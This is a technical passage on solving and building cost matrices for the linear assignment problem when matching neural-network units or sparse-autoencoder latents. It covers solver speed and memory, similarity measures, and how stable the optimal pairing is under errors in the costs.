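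SciPy's `linear_sum_assignment` omits this stage, so Larsen's code has to run a path search for every row. Optax, an optimisation library for JAX, has a routine called the Hungarian algorithm. Optax's *Assignment problem* gives the routine's running time as cubic.

Siv and colleagues compared their solver, written in Rust and C++, with SciPy 1.17.1 on 102 problems in which every row of the smaller side needs a partner. It was faster on all of them, and the Rust version's median speed-up was between 3.67 and 4.66, depending on the operating system and Python version. The square problems in their geometric tests had up to 4,096 rows. None of the test data came from neural networks, and Siv and colleagues do not claim a universal ranking of solvers. They also timed whole applications. In one, which tracks cells under a microscope, the new solver made the pairing step 5.9 times as fast as the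 stock SciPy setup, but the whole program ran only 1.03 to 1.37 times as fast because it spent most of its time on other steps. A faster solver would probably also make little difference to the total running time when matching two layers of 512 units, which takes a modern solver milliseconds. The choice of solver matters more when solving thousands of such problems or a single very large one.

### The auction algorithm

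In *A New Algorithm for the Assignment Problem*, Bertsekas (1981) proposed a different way to find the potentials. The method treats rows as people and columns as items for sale, with the similarity $a_{ij}$ as the value of item $j$ to person $i$. Each item $j$ has a price $p_j$. A person without an item chooses the item with the largest margin $a_{ij}-p_j$, takes it from anyone who holds it, and raises its price by the difference between the best and second-best margins. That is the most the price can rise while the item remains that person's best choice.

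On the two-unit example that defeated greedy matching, with similarities in tenths (9 and 8 for unit 1, 8 and 1 for unit 2) and all prices at zero, the auction takes three bids:

1. Unit 1 has margins of 9 and 8. It takes column 1, whose price rises to 1.
2. Unit 2 has margins of 7 and 1. It takes column 1, whose price rises by 6, to 7.
3. Unit 1 now has margins of 2 and 8, so it takes column 2.

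Both units have partners, and the total is 16 tenths, the optimum.

If a row's two best margins are equal, its bid does not raise the price, and two rows could keep taking the same column from each other forever. Bertsekas's 1981 algorithm handles such ties with a path search similar to the Hungarian method's. Later versions instead add a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ to every bid, so that prices always rise. At the end, each row holds a column whose margin is within $\varepsilon$ of the best available to it. Every complete pairing uses all the columns, so the prices cancel in the difference between two totals, and no pairing can beat the auction's by more than $n\varepsilon$.

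With whole-number weights, any $\varepsilon$ below $1/n$ gives an exact answer, because the total then falls short of the optimum by less than 1, and different totals differ by at least 1. With correlations, the mean similarity per pair falls short of the optimum by at most $\varepsilon$. A tolerance of 0.001 has a negligible effect on the mean, although some individual pairs may differ from those in the optimal matching. A smaller tolerance can require many more bids, because rows that compete for nearly equal columns raise prices in steps of about $\varepsilon$.

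Bertsekas tested the auction method, combined with the Hungarian method, on more than a thousand random problems with at least 20 rows. It was faster than his Hungarian code on every one, and at least ten times as fast on some problems with several hundred rows. He could not explain the speed mathematically. His Hungarian code dates from around 1980, so the test does not show how the auction method's speed compares with that of a current Jonker–Volgenant solver.

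### Learned starting potentials

An exact solver can start from any potentials that leave no reduced cost negative, and the closer they are to the final ones, the less searching remains. Yavlovich, Agbaria and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Scalable Linear Assignment Problem Optimization via Neural Dual Warm-Starts*, trained a neural network to predict the row potentials $\hat u_i$ from summary statistics of each row. They then set each column potential to the largest value that the rows allow,

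$$\hat v_j=\min_i\,(c_{ij}-\hat u_i).$$

This makes every reduced cost zero or more, however poor the prediction. A Jonker–Volgenant solver then completes the assignment, so a bad prediction slows the solver but cannot change the total cost. If the predicted potentials leave too few reduced costs at zero, the program discards the prediction and starts normally.

The predictions let the solver settle about 76% of the rows at once, compared with about 26% for the usual first stage. On matrices of uniform random costs with $n=16{,}384$, the whole procedure was about 2.0 times as fast as SciPy and 2.5 times as fast as the C++ library lap. On tables of road distances between 10,000 places in a city, it was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as SciPy. Yavlovich and colleagues trained the network only on synthetic matrices with at most 3,072 rows, so it also worked on larger and different problems. They did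 not test it on similarities between units.

Other researchers have trained networks to output the pairing itself, which is less reliable. Such a network can assign one column to two rows, and a further step has to repair the result. *Towards Deep Learning-Based Linear Assignment Problem Solvers for Multi-Object Tracking* tested two such designs in 2026 and found they did not scale reliably to larger problems.

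The timings of Yavlovich and colleagues also help estimate how long it would take to match a large dictionary of SAE latents. Their full procedure averaged 18 milliseconds at $n=1{,}024$, 0.41 seconds at 4,096, 2.0 seconds at 8,192 and 10.9 seconds at 16,384. The last doubling multiplied the time by 5.3, compared with 8 for cubic growth. SciPy would need about 22 seconds at 16,384. If each further doubling multiplies SciPy's time by between 5.3 and 8, it would take two to three minutes for 32,768 latents and one to three hours for 131,072.

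These estimates are extrapolated from random costs, and real matrices could be faster or slower. A latent whose best column is still free needs only one pass over its row, which can speed up matching between dictionaries with many clear counterparts. But Yavlovich and colleagues saw a conventional solver's time vary by up to a factor of 11 with the random seed and the order of the rows and columns. Matching at this scale is still feasible. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm on all 36 pairs of nine SAEs with 32,768 latents each.

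### Memory

For the largest dictionaries, memory usually becomes a problem before time does. The solver itself stores only a few numbers per row and column, but the cost matrix has $n^2$ entries, or about 1.07 billion for 32,768 latents.

| Latents per SAE | Double precision (8 bytes) | Single precision (4 bytes) | Half precision (2 bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 2.1 GB | 1.1 GB | 0.5 GB |
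| 32,768 | 8.6 GB | 4.3 GB | 2.1 GB |
| 131,072 | 137 GB | 69 GB | 34 GB |

Peak memory use can be much higher. SciPy converts its input to double precision, and Larsen's code makes another full copy if the caller asks for a maximum or if the matrix has more rows than columns. A single-precision similarity matrix for 32,768 latents and its two double-precision copies can therefore occupy 4.3 + 8.6 + 8.6 = 21.5 GB. Storing the matrix in double precision from the start and reversing its signs in place keeps the total at 8.6 GB.

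Lower precision is the mildest way to reduce memory use, provided the solver can use it. The solver by Siv and colleagues keeps single-precision costs as they are and does its arithmetic in double precision. Half precision rounds similarities between 0.5 and 1 to steps of about 0.0005. This rounding can lower the mean similarity of the chosen pairing by at most that much, but it turns near-ties into exact ties.

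Another remedy is to compute the similarities a block of rows at a time and keep only each latent's nearest candidates. For 131,072 latents with 100 candidates each, this leaves 13 million entries, or about 160 MB including their column numbers. SciPy's `min_weight_full_bipartite_matching` accepts such a list and treats every missing entry as a forbidden pair. But the list may not allow a complete pairing. If 101 latents all have the same 100 candidates, one of them can't be matched, and SciPy raises an error.

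Even when a complete pairing exists, it may not be the best one for the full matrix. It is optimal if every discarded pair has a cost at least as large as the sum of its row and column potentials, which one can check block by block without storing the full matrix. SciPy returns only the pairing, so this test needs a solver that also returns the potentials.

Approximate matching saves the most computation. *Motion-Compensated Weight Compression* (2026), which pairs blocks of weights in neighbouring layers, offers greedy matching on $K$ screened candidates per block as an alternative to the Hungarian algorithm. The paper gives the running time as on the order of $nK\log n$. Greedy matching guarantees only half the best total, and screening weakens that guarantee.

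Taking each latent's nearest neighbour is simpler still. It allows latents to share a partner, but for some purposes this hardly matters. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared the two rules on SAEs with 16,384 latents, and the sets of features they counted as matched overlapped by 97.8% (intersection over union). Reordering a network's units, however, requires a one-to-one pairing.

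### Sets of different sizes

Two SAEs may have different numbers of latents. With $r$ rows and $c$ columns, where $r\le c$, the solver gives every row its own column and leaves $c-r$ columns unused. The older approach adds $c-r$ dummy rows of equal cost to make the matrix square. Solvers that accept a rectangular matrix need on the order of $r^2c$ steps. For 16,384 latents against 131,072, that bound is 64 times smaller than the $c^3$ bound for the square matrix, and the rectangular matrix takes 17 GB instead of 137 GB.

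Unlike in the square problem, subtracting a constant from a column can change the answer, because some pairings use that column and others do not. Siv and colleagues therefore require column potentials to be zero or less, and zero for unused columns. Under these conditions, the potentials still add up to a lower bound on the cost of every pairing.

SciPy returns a list of rows and a list of the columns matched to them, each as long as the matrix's smaller dimension. If the matrix has more rows than columns, the $k$-th column in the list may not be matched to row $k$, so code that ignores the list of rows can assign columns to the wrong rows.

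### Forbidden pairs and unmatched units

Setting a pair's cost to infinity rules it out in SciPy's dense solver, but the solver raises an error if no complete pairing avoids the forbidden entries. A very large finite cost avoids the error, but rounding can then erase small differences in total cost. Siv and colleagues give the example of a matrix whose first row is $2^{24}$ (about 17 million) in both columns and whose second row is 1/8 and 1/4. The two pairings differ by 1/8, which disappears if the program adds up the totals in single precision. SciPy's sparse solver needs non-zero weights because an explicit zero can get lost when the program converts between storage formats. Adding the same constant to every weight solves this without changing the best pairing.

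Some solvers can also leave units unmatched, with a penalty for each. In the lap library, the `cost_limit` option sets a limit $L$, and each unmatched row or column adds $L/2$ to the total cost. Solving the full problem first and then deleting pairs that cost more than $L$ can give a different answer. Suppose $L=1$ and the cost matrix has rows $(0, 0.9)$ and $(0.9, \infty)$. The only complete pairing with finite cost uses both 0.9 entries, for a total of 1.8, and deletion removes neither because both are below the limit. Keeping only the zero-cost pair leaves one row and one column unmatched, which adds 0.5 each for a total of 1.0.

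Siv and colleagues prove that an ordinary solver gives the right answer if one first replaces every cost above $L$ with $L$ and, after solving, drops the pairs that originally cost $L$ or more. The lap source file *_lapjv.pyx* marks unmatched items with −1. In Python, an index of −1 refers to the last element of a list, so code that uses these values as indices without checking for −1 will pair every unmatched item with the last unit.

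### Missing values, ties and the sign of the costs

A unit that never activates on the test inputs has no variance, so its correlation with any other unit is zero divided by zero, which computers record as NaN ("not a number"). SciPy rejects a matrix that contains NaN. One can leave such units out, which may make the matrix rectangular, or set their similarities to zero, which makes them interchangeable and their partners arbitrary.

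Ties of this kind are easy to overlook because a solver returns one pairing without indicating that others are equally good. When there are ties, the output of SciPy's sparse solver may vary between versions, according to SciPy's documentation. Shuffling the columns, solving again and undoing the shuffle often reveals ties. If a pair changes but the total stays the same, that pair was not the only optimal choice.

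A worse error is to pass in a similarity matrix unchanged. Solvers minimise by default, so they return the pairing with the lowest total similarity. SciPy has a `maximize` option, but Optax's routine takes only a cost matrix, so the caller must negate the similarities. With `maximize` on, a forbidden pair needs a similarity of minus infinity, and SciPy rejects plus infinity as invalid. A quick test is to shuffle the units of one network and match the shuffled network to the original. A correct program recovers the shuffle exactly, provided no two units are identical.

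## Building the cost matrix

A solver finds the best pairing for whatever matrix it receives, so the costs decide what it means for two units to correspond. Researchers usually calculate them from the units' activations or from their weights. For unit $i$ of network A, let $a_i$ be the list of its activations on $N$ inputs, $\tilde a_i$ the same list with its mean subtracted from every entry, $w_i$ the unit's incoming weights and $o_i$ its outgoing weights. For an SAE latent, let $d_i$ be the decoder vector. A prime marks the same quantity in network B. The inner product $u\cdot v$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and the cosine divides it by both norms (lengths):

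$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Every measure in the table is a similarity, so its negative can serve as the cost.

| Measure | Similarity $s_{ij}$ | Needs | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product of activations | $a_i\cdot a'_j$ | The same inputs for both networks | Similar responses of different strength |
| Correlation of activations | $\cos(\tilde a_i,\tilde a'_j)$ | The same inputs, and units whose activations vary | Differences in mean and scale; non-linear relationships |
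| Cosine of incoming weights | $\cos(w_i,w'_j)$ | An aligned layer below | Biases, outgoing weights, which inputs occur in practice |
| Incoming and outgoing weights joined | $w_i\cdot w'_j+o_i\cdot o'_j$ | Aligned layers below and above, comparable scales | Which inputs occur in practice |
| Cosine of SAE decoder vectors | $\cos(d_i,d'_j)$ | SAEs of the same layer of the same model | When each latent is active |

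For SAEs, one can also compare encoder vectors in the same way. That captures what each latent detects but misses what it writes.

### Squared distance and inner product

Ainsworth and colleagues treat activation matching as a regression. They look for the reordering of B's units that brings their activations closest to A's in total squared distance. For a single pair, the squared distance is

$$\lVert a_i-a'_j\rVert^2=\lVert a_i\rVert^2+\lVert a'_j\rVert^2-2\,a_i\cdot a'_j .$$

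The first term is the same throughout row $i$, and the second is the same throughout column $j$. Together, these terms add the same amount to the total for every complete pairing, so minimising the total squared distance is the same as maximising the total inner product. The same holds for weight vectors.

This saves memory as well as time. A program can add up the inner products one batch of inputs at a time without storing all the activations.

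The two measures can produce different matchings when B has more units than A, because some columns go unused and the column norms no longer cancel. Inner products favour columns with large norms, whereas squared distances penalise a column whose norm is much larger than that of its matched row.

The argument also does not cover unsquared distances. Suppose a two-by-two matrix has distances of 1 and 1.8 in the first row, and 0 and 1 in the second. The diagonal pairing has a total of 2.0. The off-diagonal pairing, which combines a perfect pair with a poor one, has a lower total of 1.8. With squared distances, the totals are 2.0 and 3.24, so the diagonal pairing, with its two moderate pairs, has the lower total.

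### Dividing by the norms can change the pairing

Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors, and this can change which pairing is best because it multiplies the entries of a row or column by a constant. Adding a constant to those entries would not change the best pairing. In the following example, unit 2 of A has a norm of 3 and the other three units have a norm of 1.

| | Cosine with unit 1 of B | Cosine with unit 2 of B | Inner product with unit 1 of B | Inner product with unit 2 of B |
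|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 of A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Unit 2 of A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The diagonal pairing has the higher total cosine similarity, at 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 against 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, but the other pairing has the higher total inner product, at 0.7 + 1.8 = 2.5 against 0.9 + 1.5 = 2.4. Both units of A are more similar to unit 1 of B, so the best pairing matches unit 2 of B with the unit of A whose similarity drops less. The drop for unit 1 of A is 0.2 on either measure. The drop for unit 2 of A is 0.1 by cosine but 0.3 by inner product, because tripling its norm triples the difference between the two entries in its row.

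Inner products of activations therefore give priority to units that respond strongly. This is useful for reproducing the layer's activations as a whole, since an error in a strong unit changes them more, but less useful for deciding which units detect the same feature. The rescaling symmetry of ReLU layers also makes the strength of a response partly arbitrary.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, chose correlation for this reason. Written out, with $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ for the mean and standard deviation of a unit's activations over the inputs, it is

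$$s_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(a_i-\mu_i)(a'_j-\mu'_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma'_j},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the inputs. In a separate experiment, they trained a linear map to predict one network's units from another's. They first gave all channels the same scale, since otherwise the map would mostly fit the channels with large activations and neglect the rest.

The evidence is mixed on whether using correlations rather than distances matters for aligning networks. Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, got clearly better results from correlations. Ainsworth and colleagues found that the two worked equally well and kept the inner product because it was easier to implement.

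### Centring

Correlation also subtracts each unit's mean. For inner products, the effect of this step is

$$\tilde a_i\cdot\tilde a'_j=a_i\cdot a'_j-N\mu_i\mu'_j .$$

The last term multiplies a value that depends only on the row by one that depends only on the column, so it does not cancel as the norms did. Its total over a pairing is largest when units are paired in order of their means, with the highest in A matched to the highest in B, and so on down. Without centring, inner products therefore favour this order, even where the paired units respond to different inputs.

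ReLU activations are never negative, so their uncentred cosine is never negative either. Suppose two unrelated units each have an activation of 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest. They are both active on about a quarter of the inputs, which gives a cosine of 0.5, although their correlation is 0. If one is active exactly when the other is not, the cosine is 0 and the correlation is −1.

Centring discards some evidence. Li and colleagues found that units that detect similar patterns in different networks mostly have similar activation statistics, so a large difference in means can be a sign that two units do not correspond.

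Correlation measures only linear relationships. To check whether this distorted their results, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the other's, whatever the form of the relationship. They estimated it from 60,000 activation samples, sorted into bins that each held 5% of the values, with an extra bin for values near zero. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same. Mutual information is harder to estimate than correlation, and it doesn't distinguish two units that always move together from two that always move in opposite directions.

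### Which inputs, and how many

Activation matching needs no labels, but both networks must process the same inputs in the same order. The choice of inputs affects the result. Singh and Jaggi (2019) point out in *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport* that one can choose inputs to tailor the match to particular classes or domains. A sample with no pictures of animals, however, provides little information for matching units that detect fur.

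In a convolutional layer, a unit is a whole channel, which applies the same weights at many positions in the image. Li and colleagues treat every position as a separate observation, so each image gives 55 × 55 = 3,025 activations per channel in their first layer. But activations at neighbouring positions are similar, so they provide much less information than 3,025 independent inputs would.

Researchers have used very different numbers of inputs to build the cost matrix. Li and colleagues ran the entire validation set of ImageNet, a large image collection. Singh and Jaggi typically used 100 to 400 inputs, and found that even 25 gave better results than averaging networks without alignment. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Tatro and colleagues got the same alignment from 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 inputs.

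A rough calculation helps explain these results. On $N$ independent inputs, the measured correlation of two unrelated units typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.05 for 400 inputs and 0.01 for 10,000. In a row of 512 unrelated units, the highest chance correlation would be around 0.15 with 400 inputs and 0.03 with 10,000. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) reports that matched units in independently trained networks typically have a correlation of about 0.4. A few hundred inputs can therefore be enough to find a match of typical strength, but weaker matches may be indistinguishable from noise.

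Units that are rarely active need many more inputs. A unit that responds to one input in a thousand has a 67% chance of being inactive on all 400 inputs in a random sample. This is a particular problem for sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents, most of which are zero on any given input.

### Before or after the nonlinearity

Singh and Jaggi compare units' pre-activations, which are their values before the activation function. Tatro and colleagues found that the values after the activation function led to better alignments.

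Pre-activations include differences that the next layer never receives. Suppose two ReLU units have pre-activations (1, −1, −9) and (−1, 1, −9) on three inputs. Their correlation is 0.93, mainly because both are far below zero on the third input. After ReLU, the activations are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with a correlation of −0.5. The pre-activations therefore make the units look very similar even though they are never active together.

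Pre-activations still have advantages. They vary even for a unit that outputs zero on the whole sample, so the unit can still be compared with others. They also suit the averaging of networks, because averaging the weights and biases of two first-layer units exactly averages their pre-activations, but not their activations.

### Comparing incoming weights

Weight matching needs no data, so it is useful when the training data are private or lost. But it counts every weight equally, including weights that have no effect in practice. If a corner pixel is black (zero) in every image, the weight on that pixel never changes an activation, but it still enters the inner product.

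For the first layer, there is an exact relationship between the two approaches. Leaving out the biases, the inner product of two units' pre-activations over the inputs $x$ is

$$\sum_x (w_i\cdot x)(w'_j\cdot x)=w_i^\top\Big(\sum_x xx^\top\Big)w'_j .$$

The matrix in the middle records how large the inputs are and how they vary together. If the inputs are uncorrelated, with zero mean and equal variance, this matrix is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the activation measure reduces to $w_i\cdot w'_j$. Real inputs rarely meet these conditions. Neighbouring pixels, for example, tend to have similar values, so two units can have quite different weights but nearly the same responses.

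In deeper layers, weight vectors are not directly comparable, because each entry corresponds to one unit of the layer below, and the two networks number those units differently. Suppose a unit in A's second layer has incoming weights (2, 0), so it takes input only from unit 1 of the first layer. If B is the same network with the two first-layer units swapped, the corresponding unit in B has weights (0, 2). The inner product of the two vectors is zero, although the units compute the same function. Reordering B's first layer to match A's turns (0, 2) into (2, 0), which is identical to A's vector.

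Activations avoid this problem because each entry of $a_i$ corresponds to an input example, and the examples have the same order for both networks. One can therefore build the activation cost matrix for any layer without first aligning the others. The first layer's incoming weights are also directly comparable, because both networks receive the input features, such as pixels, in the same order. The last hidden layer's outgoing weights are directly comparable too, because the outputs have a fixed order.

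The cosine similarity between two units' incoming weights does not depend on their biases. A unit with incoming weight 1 and bias 0 becomes active when its input exceeds 0, while one with the same weight and a bias of −5 becomes active only above 5. The cosine similarity of their weights is still 1. One remedy is to append each unit's bias to its weight vector.

### Rescaling in ReLU layers

In *Deep Networks on Toroids* (2022), Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues remove the rescaling symmetry before matching. Starting from the first layer, they divide each hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by the norm of its incoming weights, and multiply its outgoing weights by the same norm. This leaves the network's function unchanged and gives each hidden unit's incoming weight vector length 1, so the inner products of these vectors are the cosines of the angles between them.

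Pittorino and colleagues normalise the layers from the bottom up before taking cosines between weight vectors. A cosine ignores length, so the first layer does not need this step. In the second layer, though, rescaling a first-layer unit changes only one entry of each incoming weight vector, and so changes the vector's direction. If a second-layer unit has weights (1, 1) and we multiply the activations of the first unit below it by 10, its weights must become (0.1, 1) to compensate. The unit still computes the same function, but the cosine between its old and new weights is only 0.77.

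### Joining incoming and outgoing weights

Incoming weights determine when a unit is active, and outgoing weights determine what the next layer does with its activation. Using both gives more evidence of a match. Guan (2026), in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, joins them end to end into one vector, or signature,

$$g_i=[\,w_i,\;o_i\,],$$

and matches units by the squared distance between signatures. He used this to align ten training runs of the same small classifier, matching each run to the average of all ten and repeating until the matching stopped changing. For a classifier with 2,816 inputs and 6 output classes, each signature has 2,822 entries. The outgoing weights supply only six of them, so they matter little unless they are much larger than the incoming ones.

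The inner product of two signatures is $w_i\cdot w'_j+o_i\cdot o'_j$, and rescaling changes the balance between its two parts. Doubling the incoming weights of a unit in A and halving its outgoing weights gives $2\,w_i\cdot w'_j+\tfrac12\,o_i\cdot o'_j$, although the unit's contribution to the network is unchanged. Guan did not remove this symmetry and acknowledges that it could inflate the distances. Normalising the incoming weights first, as Pittorino and colleagues do, would prevent rescaling from changing the balance.

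In a deeper network, both neighbouring layers must be in a common order. Let $W_\ell$ contain the weights into layer $\ell$, with one row per unit, and let $P_{\ell-1}$ and $P_{\ell+1}$ be the permutations that align B's neighbouring layers with A's. Ainsworth and colleagues then use the similarity matrix

$$S_\ell=W_\ell^{A}P_{\ell-1}\big(W_\ell^{B}\big)^{\top}+\big(W_{\ell+1}^{A}\big)^{\top}P_{\ell+1}W_{\ell+1}^{B}.$$

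The first term compares incoming weights and the second compares outgoing weights. Unlike with activations, one cannot solve the layers independently, because each layer's matrix depends on the permutations of its neighbours.

### Comparing SAE latents

The encoder or decoder vectors of two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model can be compared without prior alignment, because their entries correspond to the same coordinates of the model's activations. SAEs trained on different models don't share coordinates, so it is safer to compare their feature activations on the same text or images.

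Cosine similarity is the usual choice, but it ignores the length of the decoder vectors, which can be informative. In some SAEs, each latent has a threshold below which its activation is zero. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024), which matches latents across the layers of a model, proposes folding these thresholds into the encoder and decoder weights before comparing decoder vectors by squared error. The length of a decoder vector then reflects the typical size of the latent's contribution, so latents match only if their contributions are similar in both direction and size.

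Decoder vectors alone do not show when a latent is active, so two latents whose decoder vectors point in nearly the same direction may respond to different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether the effect of removing a latent carries over to its match in a second SAE. In one layer of the image model DINOv2, 208 of 512 strong matches failed the test.

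Dead latents can also end up in the cost matrix. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs with a penalty on large weights, which left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive in one of them. If training fixes the length of decoder vectors at 1, a latent whose encoder vector has shrunk to zero still has a decoder vector, and the cosines between that vector and other decoder vectors look ordinary. Jedryszek and Crook therefore count a latent as alive only if the cosine between its encoder and decoder vectors exceeds 0.1.

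### Signed or absolute similarity

Some researchers take the absolute value of the cosine, so that −0.9 counts as much as 0.9. This is correct if flipping a unit's sign leaves the network unchanged, as it does in tanh networks and in networks whose units output only the sign of their pre-activation. Pittorino and colleagues use absolute cosines only for the second type. After matching, they flip the sign of any unit that fits its partner better when flipped.

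The sign of the cosine similarity matters in a ReLU layer. Units with weights $w$ and $-w$ have an absolute cosine similarity of 1, but if they have no bias, they are never active on the same input, because $w\cdot x$ and $-w\cdot x$ cannot both be positive.

The same goes for SAE latents, whose activations are normally zero or positive. If one latent writes $d$ and another writes $-d$, they push the model's activations in opposite directions, and no positive activation of one can replace the other. Jedryszek and Crook nevertheless match latents by the absolute cosine of their decoder vectors. Under this rule, a latent with a cosine of 0.8 to one candidate and −0.95 to another counts as more similar to the second, which is nearly its opposite. Using signed cosines avoids this error. If latents have already been matched by absolute value, the opposite pairs can be found by checking the signed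 cosine of each pair.

### Comparing the inputs that activate a unit

Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, proposes comparing ReLU units by the region of input space in which they are active. For a unit with weights $w_i$ and bias $b_i$, this region is

$$R_i=\{x : w_i\cdot x+b_i>0\}.$$

The cost of a pair is the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the share of inputs that activate both units among those that activate at least one:

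$$c_{ij}=1-\frac{\lvert R_i\cap R'_j\rvert}{\lvert R_i\cup R'_j\rvert}.$$

In practice, one counts inputs from a sample. If the first unit is active on 300 inputs, the second on 400 and both on 200, then 500 inputs activate at least one of them, and the cost is 1 − 200/500 = 0.6.

Multiplying a unit's weights and bias by a positive number does not move its region, so it does not change the measure. The measure takes biases into account and never treats opposite units as equal. However, it does not reflect how strongly a unit responds once active, so it cannot distinguish between units that are active on the whole sample, though correlation could. Kutomanov removes these units and dead ones before matching, and keeps one unit from each group of units active on exactly the same inputs.

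In deeper layers, the $x$ in this definition is the output of the layer below, whose units are ordered differently in each network, so the regions are no more comparable than the weights. Recording which of the original inputs activate each unit would avoid this problem.

Kutomanov considers both real data, which show how units behave in use, and artificial samples spread evenly over the input space, many of which may resemble nothing the network will process. For a layer with 512 inputs and 2,048 units, he calculates that it takes about 2.05 million inputs to estimate each unit's activation frequency to within 0.05, with 99% confidence for all units at once. His formula allows for every possible half-space, which is far more than necessary when the units are already trained. For 2,048 fixed units and a fresh random sample, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives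 the same guarantee with about 2,600 inputs.

Kutomanov compresses long records with MinHash to compare them quickly. MinHash puts the inputs in a random order and notes the first one that activates each unit. The probability that two units share this first input equals their Jaccard similarity, so repeating the step with many random orders gives an estimate of that similarity.

Kutomanov tested the method on two networks with two inputs and 32 hidden units, both trained to tell whether a point lies inside an ellipse. With 16,000 sample points and 512 random orders, the best pairing had a mean cost of 0.170, compared with 0.156 when he used exact distances. The two pairings agreed on 28 of the 32 units. The other four had exact costs between 0.31 and 0.82, so the approximation changed only pairs that were already poor. He reads the low mean as a sign that the layers are functionally similar,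 but he gives no figure for unrelated layers and does not compare the method with correlation or weight matching.

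## How far the costs can change before the pairing does

Measured similarities always contain some error. A correlation computed on 400 inputs is typically off by about 0.05. A new sample of inputs, or a different but equally reasonable similarity measure, gives a slightly different matrix. These changes barely affect the average cost per pair, but they can change which units are paired.

Suppose two cost matrices $C$ and $C'$ differ by at most $e$ in every entry. A complete pairing uses $n$ entries, so its totals under $C$ and $C'$ differ by at most $ne$. The best pairing for $C$ therefore has a total under $C'$ that is at most $ne$ above the lowest total for $C$, and the lowest total for $C'$ is no higher than that. The same argument with the matrices exchanged shows that the lowest total for $C$ is at most $ne$ above the lowest total for $C'$. The two lowest totals therefore differ by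 at most $ne$, and the lowest average costs per pair differ by at most $e$.

The pairing has no such protection, as two units on each side are enough to show.

| Similarity | Unit 1 of B | Unit 2 of B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 of A | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Unit 2 of A | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The diagonal pairing has a total similarity of 1.80 and the other pairing 1.81. If errors raise both diagonal entries by 0.0026 and lower the other two by 0.0026, the totals become 1.8052 and 1.8048, so the diagonal pairing now has the higher total. The best average similarity changes only from 0.905 to 0.9026, but both units of A are matched to different units. Sampling error can easily be this large. For a true correlation $\rho$ and $N$ inputs, the standard error is roughly $(1-\rho^2)/\sqrt N$, or about 0.01 for a correlation of 0.9 and 400 inputs.

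A pairing chosen from the wrong matrix costs at most $2e$ more per pair than the best one, which matters little if the goal is only a high average similarity. But the pairing is very weak evidence that unit 1 of A corresponds to unit 2 of B.

### Optimality gap and stability radius

The optimality gap is the difference in total cost between the best pairing and the second best. The stability radius is the largest $e$ for which the best pairing stays optimal whenever no entry changes by more than $e$. Both are zero if two pairings tie for best.

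Let $\pi$ be the best pairing, let $\rho$ be any rival, and let $k$ be the number of rows that have different partners in the two. Rows with the same partner in both add the same amount to each total, so errors there cancel. The difference between the totals depends on only $2k$ entries, $k$ of them used by $\pi$ alone and $k$ by $\rho$ alone. Errors of at most $e$ change that difference by at most $2ke$, so $\rho$ cannot overtake $\pi$ until $2ke$ exceeds its extra cost. Errors can reach this limit exactly, by raising the $k$ entries of $\pi$ by $e$ and lowering those of $\rho$ by $e$. Every rival therefore sets a limit on $e$, and the radius is the lowest of these limits:

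$$r=\min_{\rho\ne\pi}\frac{\text{cost}(\rho)-\text{cost}(\pi)}{2k}.$$

Friedlander (2026) proves this formula in *Smoothed analysis of stability radii for the assignment problem*. The formula goes back to work by Sotskov, Leontev and Gordeev in 1995. In the two-unit example, the gap is 0.01 and $k$ is 2, so the radius is 0.01/4 = 0.0025.

Two pairings cannot differ in just one row, so $k$ lies between 2 and $n$, and the gap lies between $4r$ and $2nr$. The second-best pairing does not always set the radius. Suppose swapping two units adds 0.02 to the cost of the best pairing and rearranging ten adds 0.05. The swap gives the second-best pairing, but it can beat the best one only if errors exceed 0.02/4 = 0.005, whereas the rearrangement can do so once errors exceed 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

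*Global Sensitivity Analysis for the Linear Assignment Problem* (Michael, Wood and colleagues, 2020) uses a cost matrix with rows (91, 33, 15), (5, 86, 92) and (85, 9, 42). The matrix has six complete pairings.

| Columns taken by rows 1, 2, 3 | Total cost | Extra cost | Rows changed ($k$) | Extra cost / $2k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 29 | – | – | – |
| 2, 1, 3 | 80 | 51 | 2 | 12.75 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 186 | 157 | 2 | 39.25 |
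| 1, 3, 2 | 192 | 163 | 2 | 40.75 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 210 | 181 | 3 | 30.17 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 219 | 190 | 3 | 31.67 |

The gap is 51 and the radius is 12.75. In this case the runner-up, in which rows 1 and 3 exchange columns, sets both.

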